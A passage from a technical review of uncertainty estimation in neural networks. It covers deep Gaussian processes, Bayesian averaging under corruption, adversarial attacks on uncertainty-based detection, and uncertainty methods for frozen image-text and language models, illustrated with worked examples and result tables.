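| Letters, Japanese characters | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Letters, Japanese characters | 10 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

These results are for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. A linear detector usually gained one or two points. Gains were larger on some non-image tasks. For a network that identifies six European languages, adding the cosine spread raised the random forest's AUROC for recognising Tongan as unfamiliar from 0.77 to 0.92.

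Every detector was given at least ten unfamiliar examples, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those of methods given none. The digit classifier also doesn't use the cosine spread to compute its probabilities, so the spread can trigger a warning about an image but doesn't change the classifier's reported confidence.

### Gaussian processes that pass distributions between layers

A Gaussian process with a distance-based kernel becomes uncertain away from its training data. Stacking several of them gives a deep Gaussian process, which can learn more complicated functions, but Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2020) argue in *Hierarchical Gaussian Processes with Wasserstein-2 Kernels* that this uncertainty is often lost between layers.

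To save computation, each layer summarises its data with a limited number of inducing points, whose positions and values it learns. The layer's variance then has two parts. One is uncertainty about the values at the inducing points. The other grows with distance from those points, so it should be the part that identifies an unfamiliar input.

When the first layer works correctly, it maps a familiar input to a narrow Gaussian and an unfamiliar one to the layer's prior, a wide Gaussian centred on zero. An ordinary deep Gaussian process then draws a sample from that Gaussian and passes only the sample to the next layer. If the sample falls near an inducing point, the next layer treats the input as familiar. With many inducing points spread across the range of possible samples, this happens nearly every time. In a toy regression problem, Popescu and colleagues found that the distance-based part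 of the variance fell to zero in the hidden layers for all inputs.

The total variance can still be larger for the unfamiliar input, because different samples lead to different outputs. After two layers, it is approximately

(variance of layer 2 at the mean) + (slope of layer 2)² × (variance from layer 1)

Whether this works depends on the second layer's slope. Suppose the variance from the first layer is 0.04 for a familiar input and 1 for an unfamiliar one, and the second layer has a slope of 1 at the familiar input's mean but 0.1 at the unfamiliar input's mean of zero. The second terms, which are the squared slope times the first-layer variance, are then 0.04 and 0.01. If the first terms are equal, the unfamiliar input has the smaller total variance. Popescu and colleagues turn this into a condition on the two slopes, but training does not guarantee that a network satisfies it.

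A common remedy is to start each layer from a linear projection of its input instead of from zero. The projection usually comes from principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training data vary most. This prevents the variance from disappearing in the hidden layers. But when the projection reduces the number of dimensions, inputs that differ from the training data only in the discarded directions get a low variance, much as in feature collapse.

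Popescu and colleagues instead let the next layer compare whole Gaussians. The Wasserstein-2 distance measures how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. For two Gaussians in one coordinate, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it has a simple form:

W² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

The corresponding similarity, or kernel, is exp(−W²/ℓ²) with length scale ℓ. Two Gaussians with the same mean are therefore dissimilar if one is much wider than the other.

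This kernel can't be used alone. Before training, the first layer gives every input the same Gaussian, so all inputs would be indistinguishable in the next layer. Popescu and colleagues multiply this kernel by an ordinary kernel that compares samples, which keeps different inputs distinguishable. In this hybrid version, the inducing points also become Gaussians.

For example, suppose the prior variance and ℓ are both 1, and the second layer has one noise-free inducing point with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. An unfamiliar input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its sample is exactly 0. The ordinary kernel gives a similarity of 1, so the second layer's variance is zero. In the hybrid kernel, W² is 0.81 and the similarity is 0.44, which leaves a variance of 0.80. A familiar input with mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 and the same sample would have zero variance with either kernel.

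The example assumes that the inducing Gaussians are about as wide as those of familiar inputs. Popescu and colleagues also assume this in their argument. If the training data include many badly blurred images, some inducing points may be wide too. An unfamiliar image could then resemble a blurred familiar one, because the kernel uses the width of an embedding but has no information about what caused it.

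Popescu and colleagues report better predictions on medium and large datasets, and better detection of unfamiliar inputs on artificial and real data. Their follow-up, *Distributional Gaussian Process Layers for Outlier Detection in Image Segmentation* (2021), adapted the approach to label the tissue type at each point in a brain scan. Unlike earlier deep Gaussian processes, the model was nearly as accurate as the U-Net, a standard network for this task. On scans with tumours, its uncertainty identified the abnormal regions better than earlier Bayesian networks did, and better than methods that learn to reconstruct healthy scans and look for errors. A tumour is a more realistic test than a different dataset, because most of the scan is familiar and the model has to find the unfamiliar part.

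### When averaging makes corrupted images harder to classify

A classifier should become less confident on a noisy photograph but still classify it correctly when it can. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that averaging over weights worked well on clean test images but was often less accurate than a point estimate on corrupted ones. They sampled the weights of whole networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so a crude approximation of the posterior probably wasn't the cause.

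They trace the problem to weights that the training data don't determine. In MNIST, the pixels near the corners are 0 (black) in every training image, so the weights attached to them keep their prior variance, like the digit classifier's second weight. A point estimate trained with a Gaussian prior sets these weights to zero, because the prior favours small values.

Suppose noise gives a value of 0.5 to 100 pixels that are black in every training image. These pixels don't affect the point estimate's prediction. But if each weight has a prior variance of 0.1, they add a random amount to each first-layer unit, with variance 100 × 0.5² × 0.1 = 2.5, or a standard deviation of about 1.6. The later layers then receive different features in each sampled network, even though the digit in the middle is still easy to read. The same can happen with any combination of pixels that is constant in the training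 images, not just with individual black pixels.

This is consistent with the result that a Gaussian centred on the trained head weights leaves every two-class prediction unchanged. In that case, only the head is uncertain, and its errors are symmetrical around the trained logit. The effects of uncertain first-layer weights pass through many nonlinear units, so they may not cancel.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with little variance in directions where the training images hardly vary. In the example, reducing the prior variance to 0.001 would reduce the added variance to 0.025, and the noisy border would have almost no effect. The prior improves accuracy under several kinds of corruption, but it also removes uncertainty that could have helped with other inputs. If an unfamiliar symbol has strokes near the corners, those strokes would barely affect the prediction either. The undetermined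 weights make a Bayesian network uncertain about new kinds of input, so a developer has to decide which changes to an image the classifier should ignore and which should lower its confidence.

Not every form of averaging has this problem. In an ensemble of separately trained point estimates, each network can set the undetermined weights close to zero, so the ensemble is also largely insensitive to the noisy border. This fits the broad comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, in which methods that average over several models gave strong results on shifted data. The exact posterior keeps the prior's full uncertainty about those weights, so an ensemble does better here partly because it is further from that posterior.

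## Whether the uncertainty reveals deliberately altered inputs

Someone who wants to get a malicious file past a filter can change it just enough that the classifier labels it harmless. Such an adversarial input stays close to an ordinary one, unlike noise images scaled by 2,000. If uncertainty rose on these inputs, the filter could pass them to a person for checking.

Distance from the training data alone gives only a weak reason to expect the uncertainty to reveal deliberately altered inputs. With an RBF kernel, the variance of a Gaussian process is only 1% of its prior value at a tenth of a length scale from a single training input, and 22% at half a length scale. An attacker who can cross the decision boundary with such a short move barely raises the variance. If the attacker continues until the input is close to a training example of the wrong class, the variance falls again, because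 it depends on where the training inputs are, not on their labels.

### The Gaussian process latent variable model

A Gaussian process latent variable model gives each input a position in a low-dimensional space, along with a variance. It extends principal component analysis, which models each feature of an input as a linear function of a few coordinates. The latent variable model replaces that linear function with a smooth one drawn from a Gaussian process.

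Take N training emails and list the values of one feature, such as how often the word "free" appears in each. If email i has position zᵢ, the model assumes that this list x has the distribution

x ~ N(0, K + βI), with Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / (2ℓ²))

where β is the noise variance and ℓ is the length scale. The same K applies to every feature. Training adjusts the positions to maximise the product of these densities over all features, so emails with similar features end up close together. It doesn't use the labels. A new input should get a high variance if its position is in an empty region. (The same model can also add uncertainty to frozen image-text models.)

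In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) tested whether altered inputs get a larger variance. Their four two-class tasks were detecting PDF malware, detecting spam emails, and distinguishing handwritten 3s from 8s and 1s from 9s. Positions had 32 coordinates for spam and 6 for the other tasks. A support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, classified each input by its position. It never received the variance, so the experiment measured the uncertainty but did not propagate it.

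| Task | Average variance, unaltered inputs | Average variance, altered inputs (range over attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 0.068 | 0.055 to 0.278 |
| Spam | 0.0000023 | 0.0000014 to 0.0001 |
| Digits, 1 versus 9 | 0.0083 | 0.0058 to 0.0085 |
| Digits, 3 versus 8 | 0.0208 | 0.0207 to 0.0208 |

Grosse and colleagues summarise the malware result as a rise from 0.068 to 0.074 or 0.08, and the digit results as rises of at most 0.0005. The full results in the table vary more and include decreases. The averages also cover altered inputs that the classifier still classified correctly, including most of the altered malware.

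The 3-versus-8 task gives the clearest negative result. One set of small, optimised changes to the inputs cut accuracy from 97.6% to 43.2%, while the average variance went from 0.0208 to 0.0207. Passing that variance to the classifier would not have made it noticeably less confident.

### Rejecting inputs outside the usual range

Grosse and colleagues also tested a Gaussian process classifier that works directly on the features. It gives each input a variance and a mean score, which plays the role of the logit. They rejected any input whose mean or variance lay outside a 95% range calculated from unaltered test inputs. The ranges in the table below cover the results for different attacks.

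| Task | Rejected, unaltered | Rejected, features changed by 0.4 | Rejected, small optimised changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8.1% | 89–100% | 0–0.2% |
| Digits, 1 versus 9 | 8.9% | 48–100% | 0–0.2% |
| Digits, 3 versus 8 | 0.4% | 0–0.05% | 0% |
| Malware | 11.0% | 0% | not tested |

The optimised changes in the last column are as small as possible in Euclidean length. Grosse and colleagues suggest that they may be hard to detect because the RBF kernel also measures Euclidean distance. For malware, they tested optimised changes that instead alter as few features as possible. The rule rejected 7% to 11% of the altered files, which was no higher than the rate for unaltered files.

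The rule itself probably caused some of the failures. When the malware features changed by 0.4, the average size of the mean score fell from 0.31 to almost zero for three of the four attacks. A Gaussian process is expected to return to its prior in this way, which gives a probability of one half. But the rule rejected nothing, probably because zero lies within the usual range, between the positive scores of one class and the negative scores of the other. On the 3-versus-8 task, the average size was only about 0.00000001 even for unaltered digits, so an attack could hardly reduce the confidence further.

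The small changes on the 1-versus-9 task also lowered the classifier's confidence, a signal that the rule missed. The most damaging set of changes cut accuracy from 99.6% to 56.6% and the average size of the logit from 3.49 to 0.18. A logit of 0.18 gives a confidence of 0.54, so rejecting low-confidence predictions would probably have caught many of these digits.

### A Gaussian process on a network's embedding

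Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, did propagate the uncertainty. They replaced the linear head of a small image network with a Gaussian process and trained both parts together. On unaltered MNIST digits, this hybrid was 99.3% accurate and the ordinary network 99.0%.

Bradshaw and colleagues then ran an optimised attack on 1,000 test digits, and it failed to find an error in the hybrid for 381 of them. Where it succeeded, the changes were on average 0.529 longer than those that fooled the ordinary network, with pixel values between −1 and 1. They also gave the hybrid digits altered to fool the ordinary network. The hybrid's predictions approached uniform probabilities as the changes grew. Its error rate was lower than the ordinary network's but similar to that of a deeper ordinary network, so the Gaussian process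 was not needed to gain this much accuracy.

One result suggests that the attacks on the hybrid were too weak. With a simpler, one-step attack, the hybrid made more errors on images altered to fool the other network than on images altered to fool the hybrid itself. An attack designed for a model should normally cause at least as many errors as one designed for another model. If it causes fewer, it has probably missed some that exist. Both attacks also targeted only the label, so they did not test whether someone could raise the hybrid's confidence in a wrong answer.

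The evidence is stronger for unaltered but unfamiliar images. On SVHN house numbers, the hybrid trained on MNIST was right slightly less often than the ordinary network (27.6% against 30.4%), but its cross-entropy was much lower (2.15 against 4.69). Uniform predictions would give 2.30. The Gaussian process therefore made the hybrid less confident in its many errors, without raising cross-entropy on familiar digits (0.038 against 0.039).

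### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

An attacker who knows that low confidence triggers a check can look for inputs that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, did this with Gaussian process classifiers on five small two-class tasks. They searched for the smallest change to an input that would give a wrong label with about 95% confidence and no more uncertainty than the original input. The attack always succeeded, although confidence was often about 94.8%, just below the target.

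Keeping the uncertainty low made the attack only slightly harder. On the 3-versus-8 digits, the average size of the change rose from 0.029 to 0.030. Bayesian neural networks also misclassified many of the altered inputs, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. Grosse and colleagues conclude that such uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence.

Later methods combined a distance-based head with an encoder trained to roughly preserve distances. One of them, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) of Liu and colleagues, averages the softmax over a Gaussian distribution of logits. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest methods that need only one model. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on SNGP, two other distance-based methods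 and ensembles. These classifiers would have rejected the unfamiliar images used in the attacks, but accepted them with high confidence after small changes.

The attacker here deliberately produces something like feature collapse. The encoder's upper bound, L₂, may be too loose to prevent it. If L₂ is 50, the bound allows an input change of length 0.1 to move the embedding by up to 5, which may be far enough to reach a familiar cluster.

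Uncertain weights don't solve the problem either. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tested four kinds of Bayesian neural network against attackers with full knowledge of the model. To measure detection, they mixed equal numbers of ordinary and altered images, rejected the most uncertain ones first and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. Random rejection scores 50. Rejecting every altered image first would score about 85, and rejecting every ordinary image first would score about 15. (Feng and colleagues give these limits as 87.5 and 12.5, which treats the accuracy curves as straight lines.)

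The table shows results for a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. The last column gives results from a separate test, in which the attacker altered clothing images to make them look familiar to the digit classifier.

| Method | Accuracy, before → after attack | Detection of altered digits | Detection of clothing, before → after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% → 0.6% | 60.2 | 83.9 → 47.2 |
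| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% → 0.5% | 27.3 | 83.9 → 20.0 |
| Variational inference over weights | 99.2% → 0.6% | 20.3 | 83.9 → 18.0 |
| Variational inference over functions | 99.3% → 0.6% | 17.5 | 84.1 → 15.5 |

The two variational methods fit a simpler distribution to the posterior. For every method except Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, rejecting uncertain images worked much worse than rejecting images at random, because the altered images had lower uncertainty than the ordinary ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stayed above chance on altered digits, which suggests that a better approximation of the posterior makes the uncertainty harder to manipulate. But it didn't protect the labels, and its detection score on a second dataset was 41.3.

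Feng et al. found that coding errors explained earlier claims that Bayesian networks resist attack. Carbone et al. and Bortolussi et al. had reported 97.0% accuracy under attack for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST. Their code applied the softmax twice and had numerical problems that left the attack with little information about which way to change the input. With these errors fixed, accuracy under attack was 2.2%.

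The choice of attack matters as much as the code. On the same MNIST networks, detection scores were 75 to 89 under a one-step attack and 17.5 to 60.2 under the strongest attack. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) reports that the uncertainty bands of distance-aware models for machine wear remained stable under a one-step attack. That is encouraging for accidental disturbances, but it is little evidence of how the models would handle a determined attacker.

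Attackers can also raise uncertainty. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, trained a very small Bayesian network on MNIST and altered images by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. Lowering the entropy of predictions on notMNIST letters nearly removed the entropy difference between letters and digits. Raising the entropy on digits was even easier. An attacker who can't get a bad input past a filter could therefore alter many ordinary inputs so that the filter sends them to its human reviewers and overloads them.

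Attacks can reduce uncertainty even when they don't target it. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) studied CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. On most of 16 datasets, CLIP's predictions had lower entropy on attacked images than on clean ones, so wrong answers looked more certain. Training on attacked images with an extra term for uncertainty reduced this effect.

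### Limits on small changes and tests on batches

A distance-based classifier can limit how easily an attacker turns one confident answer into another, but it can't show that an input close to the training data has the right label. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) derives such a limit, the minimum distance an attacker must move an input to change a confident classification into a confident wrong one.

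A rough calculation shows why such a bound exists. The mean score of a Gaussian process classifier is a weighted sum of RBF bumps, and no bump of height 1 is steeper than 0.61/ℓ. If the absolute weights sum to A, the score can't change faster than 0.61A/ℓ. A confidence of 0.95 requires a score of at least 2.94, since averaging over variance only lowers confidence. To go from 0.95 for one class to 0.95 for the other, the score must therefore change by 5.89, and the input must move at least

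5.89ℓ / (0.61A) ≈ 9.7ℓ / A

With ℓ = 1 and A = 20, this distance is 0.49. A longer length scale or smaller weights would increase it but also make a complicated boundary harder to fit. The 2019 paper reports a similar trade-off between robustness and accuracy. If an encoder comes first, the bound applies to the embedding. An encoder that stretches distances by a factor of up to 50 reduces the guaranteed distance between inputs to about 0.01.

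A defender can also train the classifier on attacked inputs, which Feng and colleagues consider the only approach that has reliably withstood strong attacks in practice. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) builds a model of the attacker into Bayesian training and tests the resulting method against attacks including the strongest one from Feng and colleagues. This protection comes from anticipating the attack rather than from uncertainty about regions without data.

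Embedding spread can still reveal an attack when the defender looks at several inputs together. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones, measuring how widely each group's embeddings are spread and how each embedding varies when random noise is added to its image. When attacks changed the images by at most 4 out of 255 brightness levels, the test detected them almost every time from batches of only ten images, while keeping the false-alarm rate at a chosen level. It also held up against an attack designed to evade it.

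Unlike a classifier's confidence, the test compares a batch of images with a trusted set of clean ones. It can show that the batch differs from the clean set, but not which image is responsible, and harmless changes in the images can also trigger it. It does not change the classifier's probabilities.

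## Adding uncertainty to large pretrained models

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers trained the encoder themselves. Many developers now download a large encoder that someone else trained on millions of images or documents, keep its weights fixed and train only a small head. They have all the data for the head, so its weight uncertainty is no harder to estimate than before. But the encoder usually gives a single vector for each input, and the data that would show which inputs it handles well may be private. To get embedding uncertainty, developers have to use a variance supplied with the encoder, fit a separate model to its embeddings, or estimate the uncertainty in the encoder's final weights.

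### A Bayesian head on a frozen encoder

In *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026) fit a Bayesian head without gradient descent. They use four sizes of DINOv3, a family of image encoders trained without labels. The largest of the four turns each image into 1,280 numbers.

Each class k has a weight vector with a Gaussian posterior. The mean μₖ differs between classes, but all classes share one covariance Σ. For fitting, the method replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no question for each class, and treats each answer as the sign of a hidden score, wₖ · z plus standard Gaussian noise. If the hidden scores were known, ordinary linear regression would give the weights. Since they aren't, the method alternates between two steps:

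1. Estimate each hidden score from the current weights and the label. With a = μₖ · z, the estimate is a + φ(a)/Φ(a) for the correct class and a − φ(a)/Φ(−a) for every other class, where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ its cumulative distribution function.
2. Fit a linear regression to these estimates, which gives new means.

If a is 0, the estimate is 0.80 for the correct class and −0.80 for the others. If a is already 3 for the correct class, the estimate rises by only 0.004.

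Each image adds zzᵀ to the inverse of Σ whatever its label, so all the classes share one covariance matrix. A Laplace approximation multiplies that term by p(1 − p), which is tiny for confident predictions. In the digit example, the first weight's variance therefore falls from 1 to 0.01 after 25 images, compared with about 1,400 for the Laplace approximation (the two methods scale their scores slightly differently).

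With a posterior that narrows this quickly, averaging would soon have little effect. The method counters this by adding a small variance q to every weight before each batch of images, as if the correct weights drifted over time. If a batch adds precision λ in some direction, the variance v there settles where the two effects balance:

1/v = 1/(v + q) + λ, so v ≈ √(q/λ) for small q

In a direction that no image covers, λ is zero and the variance grows by q with every batch. With q = 0.0001, it would rise from 1 to 4 over the 30,000 batches that Marković and colleagues used. This makes the head's predictions less confident in such directions, but by an amount that depends on how long training lasts.

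To make a prediction, the head divides every class score by

s(z) = √(1 + q‖z‖² + zᵀΣz)

which acts as a temperature for each input, like the square root in the sigmoid approximation. Far along a ray, s grows in proportion to the embedding's length, so confidence has a limit below 1, as in the last-layer theorem.

On five image tasks with 37 to 196 classes, Marković and colleagues compared this head with a temperature-scaled ordinary head and an earlier Bayesian last layer fitted by gradient descent. With the largest encoder, the new head had the highest accuracy and the lowest cross-entropy on all five tasks. On Stanford Cars, it reached 92.9% accuracy and a cross-entropy of 0.257, compared with 88.4% and 0.372 for the ordinary head. With the smallest encoder, the new head had a higher cross-entropy than the ordinary head on three of the five tasks.

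These gains are weak evidence that propagating uncertainty helps. Dividing all the scores by the same number can't change which is highest, so the higher accuracy must come from better mean weights, as Marković and colleagues point out. On Stanford Cars, errors fell by 39% and cross-entropy by 31%, so the better means could account for the entire improvement.

They also tested whether confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images each head accepts when the confidence threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

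| Familiar images, unfamiliar images | Ordinary head with temperature scaling | Earlier Bayesian last layer | Closed-form Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

The uncertainty probably contributes here, but the mean weights also differ. On familiar CIFAR-100 images, the closed-form head was slightly more accurate than the other two heads but had the highest cross-entropy (0.203, against 0.188 for the ordinary head). The table measures only ranking, and all the images have valid pixel values, so the results don't test the limit along a ray.

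Marković and colleagues also trained the largest encoder together with each head on ImageNet. They tested whether confidence separated ordinary ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of the same kinds of objects. For all three heads, AUROC peaked partway through training and then fell by 0.03 to 0.07, while accuracy and cross-entropy on the renditions held steady or improved. The ordinary head lost about as much as the closed-form one, so the last layer's uncertainty neither caused nor prevented the decline.

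### Variance that comes with the encoder

If a pretrained encoder could also output a reliable variance, developers could reuse that variance as easily as the embeddings. In *URL*, Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) tested whether the methods then available could produce such a variance. They trained models on ImageNet with eleven methods, including hedged instance embeddings, SNGP and Monte Carlo dropout, and applied the models unchanged to photographs of birds, cars and products from classes outside the training data.

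The original class list doesn't apply to these photographs, so an embedding counts as correct if its nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. The score is the AUROC, which measures how well the uncertainty separates incorrect embeddings from correct ones.

The best method, contrastive learning with a learned spread for each embedding, scored 0.569. A network that predicts its own training loss scored 0.568, while an ordinary classifier trained on the target classes scored 0.68. Learned spreads and predicted losses generally transferred better than the entropy of the class probabilities. This seems reasonable, since a photograph of an unusual lamp may be hard to assign to any ImageNet class and still have an embedding close to those of other photographs of the same lamp. Ensembles also transferred poorly, but their members shared one encoder and differed only in their heads, so this did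 not test separately trained networks.

This benchmark is stricter than a test of detecting unfamiliar images. A variance that rises equally for every bird photograph would separate birds from ImageNet, but it would score 0.5 here because it would be the same for birds the encoder has misplaced and birds it hasn't. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024) continued this work by studying pretrained visual uncertainties. Other researchers have instead added uncertainty to encoders that were already trained.

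### A Gaussian process fitted to frozen embeddings

*Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* (Venkataramanan, Bodesheim and Denzler, 2025) adds uncertainty to CLIP and BLIP, two models that give images and texts comparable embeddings. Its method, GroVE, uses the Gaussian process latent variable model that Grosse and colleagues had applied to emails and digits, but here the features are the frozen model's embedding. Each image and its caption share one position in a space of 5 or 10 dimensions. One Gaussian process maps that position to the image embedding and another to the text embedding. A second term in the training loss pulls the two predicted Gaussians together.

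For a new image, GroVE starts from a random position and adjusts it until the Gaussian process reproduces the image's CLIP embedding as well as possible. The process supplies a mean and a variance for each of the embedding's 512 coordinates. Both return to their prior values far from the training positions, which should prevent extreme confidence there. However, the search may place an unusual embedding near the training positions, because a position's 5 coordinates can't express every way in which 512 numbers can be unusual.

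Replacing the mean has a cost. The table shows how often CLIP's first search result was correct, with its original embeddings and with GroVE's.

| Dataset | Image to text, CLIP → GroVE | Text to image, CLIP → GroVE |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k (everyday photographs) | 80.1% → 56.9% | 54.3% → 24.1% |
| MS-COCO (everyday photographs) | 71.5% → 51.2% | 51.5% → 28.8% |
| CUB (bird species) | 53.2% → 30.7% | 14.1% → 34.3% |
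| Flowers (flower species) | 35.7% → 40.2% | 10.9% → 37.9% |

Venkataramanan and colleagues grouped the searches by uncertainty and measured how steadily accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. The best possible score was 1. For image-to-text search, GroVE scored between 0.46 and 0.79 on the four datasets. The similarity of CLIP's original embeddings can also be used as an uncertainty score, and it did fairly well on everyday photographs (0.51 and 0.52) but scored 0 on birds and flowers. A developer might therefore keep CLIP's embeddings for searching and use GroVE's variance only as a warning, but these scores don't show whether the variance would predict the original CLIP's errors.

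The variance transferred unevenly to other datasets. After training on MS-COCO, GroVE scored 0.69 on flowers and 0.41 on birds for image-to-text search, but only 0.09 and 0.04 for text-to-image search.

GroVE also had the lowest calibration error on questions about images, 0.24 compared with 0.56 for the original BLIP, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.5%. But it computes confidence by applying a softmax to the candidate answers' uncertainties and subtracting the result from 1, not by averaging a head's predictions over the embedding. Ten equally uncertain answers would therefore each get a confidence of 0.9. With the standard settings, GroVE took 392 milliseconds per example, compared with 30 for CLIP alone.

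### Covariance from the encoder's final layers

*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents BayesVLM, a method that leaves CLIP's mean embeddings unchanged. CLIP's image encoder ends with a matrix P that turns an internal feature vector φ into the embedding Pφ, and its text encoder ends with a similar matrix. BayesVLM fits a Laplace approximation to these two matrices only.

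CLIP's training loss compares every image in a batch with every caption, so the images can't count as independent examples. To get around this, BayesVLM holds the captions fixed while it estimates the uncertainty of P. Each image then becomes a classification example whose correct class is its own caption. The text matrix gets the same treatment with the images held fixed. The resulting covariance for an image embedding is

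C = (φᵀA⁻¹φ) · B⁻¹

where A describes which internal features are common in the training data, and B how strongly the loss constrains each direction of the embedding. Both include a contribution from the prior.

This embedding uncertainty comes from uncertainty in the weights of the encoder's last layer. The first factor is a single number that grows when φ points in a direction that is rare in the training data. The matrix B⁻¹ is the same for every image, so the covariance has the same shape whether an object's colour or its outline is hidden in the photograph. Two images with the same φ also get the same covariance, so feature collapse in the earlier layers limits this method too.

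CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embedding of a text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". Let g and h be the mean image and text embeddings, with variances cᵢ and sᵢ for their coordinates. BayesVLM approximates their cosine similarity by a Gaussian with

mean = Σ gᵢhᵢ / (L_g · L_h)
variance = Σ (gᵢ²sᵢ + hᵢ²cᵢ + sᵢcᵢ) / (L_g² · L_h²)

where L_g² = Σ(gᵢ² + cᵢ) and L_h² = Σ(hᵢ² + sᵢ). The numerator of the variance contains the same three terms as the formula for an uncertain head and embedding, with the text embedding in the role of the weights. The method multiplies the cosine by CLIP's scale factor to get a logit, then applies the sigmoid approximation extended to several classes.

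Suppose the scale factor is 100 and an image has cosines of 0.30 with "dog" and 0.25 with "cat". Without uncertainty, the logits differ by 5 and the confidence in "dog" is 0.993. Now let the image embedding have length 1 and a total variance of 0.5, spread evenly over 512 coordinates, and let the text embeddings have no variance. The image variance increases L_g, which shrinks the logit difference to 4.08 and lowers the confidence to 0.983. Each logit also has a variance of 6.5, and dividing the logits by √(1 + π·6.5/8) to account for it lowers the confidence to 0.897.

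That last step can reduce confidence too much because it treats the classes separately. If the "dog" and "cat" text embeddings have a cosine of 0.9, an error in the image embedding shifts both logits by similar amounts and largely cancels in their difference. Using the variance of that difference gives a confidence of 0.965 instead of 0.897.

In this method, moving φ farther out along a ray from the origin does not change the confidence. If φ becomes 100 times longer, the embedding's mean and standard deviations also become 100 times larger, so the mean and variance of the cosine stay the same. Confidence can fall only if φ points in an unusual direction.

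On seven ordinary image datasets, BayesVLM reduced CLIP's average expected calibration error from 6.2% to 2.3%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 3.8%. Both methods had an average cross-entropy of about 1.02, slightly better than plain CLIP's 1.09. Baumann and colleagues also ran tests on two harder datasets, ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong) and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings).

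| Method | ImageNet-A: accuracy | Cross-entropy | Calibration error | ImageNet-Sketch: accuracy | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 25.9% | 3.77 | 33% | 51.0% | 2.37 | 16% |
| CLIP with temperature scaling | 25.9% | 3.22 | 18% | 51.0% | 2.29 | 13% |
| BayesVLM | 26.7% | 3.36 | 23% | 50.6% | 2.24 | 8% |

BayesVLM was better calibrated than temperature scaling on the drawings but worse on the difficult photographs. This is probably because drawings have unusual features throughout, while a photograph of a small or off-centre animal can have ordinary features that suggest the wrong class. Temperature scaling uses a single temperature, so it lowers confidence in both cases.

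Baumann and colleagues also tested propagation on models that output their own variance. For PCME++, an image-text model, they compared class probabilities computed from the means alone with probabilities that included the variance. Including the variance barely changed accuracy, but it lowered the average calibration error from 12.5% to 6.7%, with an improvement on all seven datasets. For ProLIP, a similar model, calibration improved on four datasets and worsened on the three where it had been best, with calibration error rising from 1.1% to 3.5% on ImageNet-R, for example. One would expect this pattern if propagation mainly lowered confidence on all inputs, which improves calibration only to the extent that the model was overconfident.

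BayesVLM needs examples of the encoder's training data to estimate A and B, and many companies don't release theirs. Substituting another collection of web images and captions worked well for CLIP. Calibration error was lower on five of the seven datasets and higher on the other two. The method did worse when the substitute images were blurred, and at the strongest blur, calibration error on photographs of food rose from 1.7% to 11.5%. For SigLIP, a Google model with private training data, BayesVLM had a higher calibration error than the unmodified model on four of the seven datasets. So a substitute collection can work, but a developer would have to check it on labelled examples.

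### Fine-tuned language models

Language models are usually too large to retrain fully, so developers often adapt them with LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, that contain far fewer numbers. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives A and B a probability distribution controlled by a small random matrix for each, and averages the model's predictions over four samples. Because these adapters are inside the model, the uncertainty affects the embeddings as well as the final scores.

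They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They tested it on ARC, another set of science questions, and on computer science, engineering, law and health questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. The table averages the results within each group and compares Bayesian-LoRA with point-estimate LoRA and with Laplace approximations applied after training.

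| Method | Calibration error, OpenBookQA | Calibration error, ARC | Calibration error, MMLU | Cross-entropy, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate LoRA | 9.8% | 19.0% | 35.5% | 2.08 |
| With temperature scaling | 7.2% | 7.9% | 18.2% | 1.41 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 5.4% | 18.1% | 34.3% | 1.34 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 3.5% | 4.3% | 17.2% | 1.39 |
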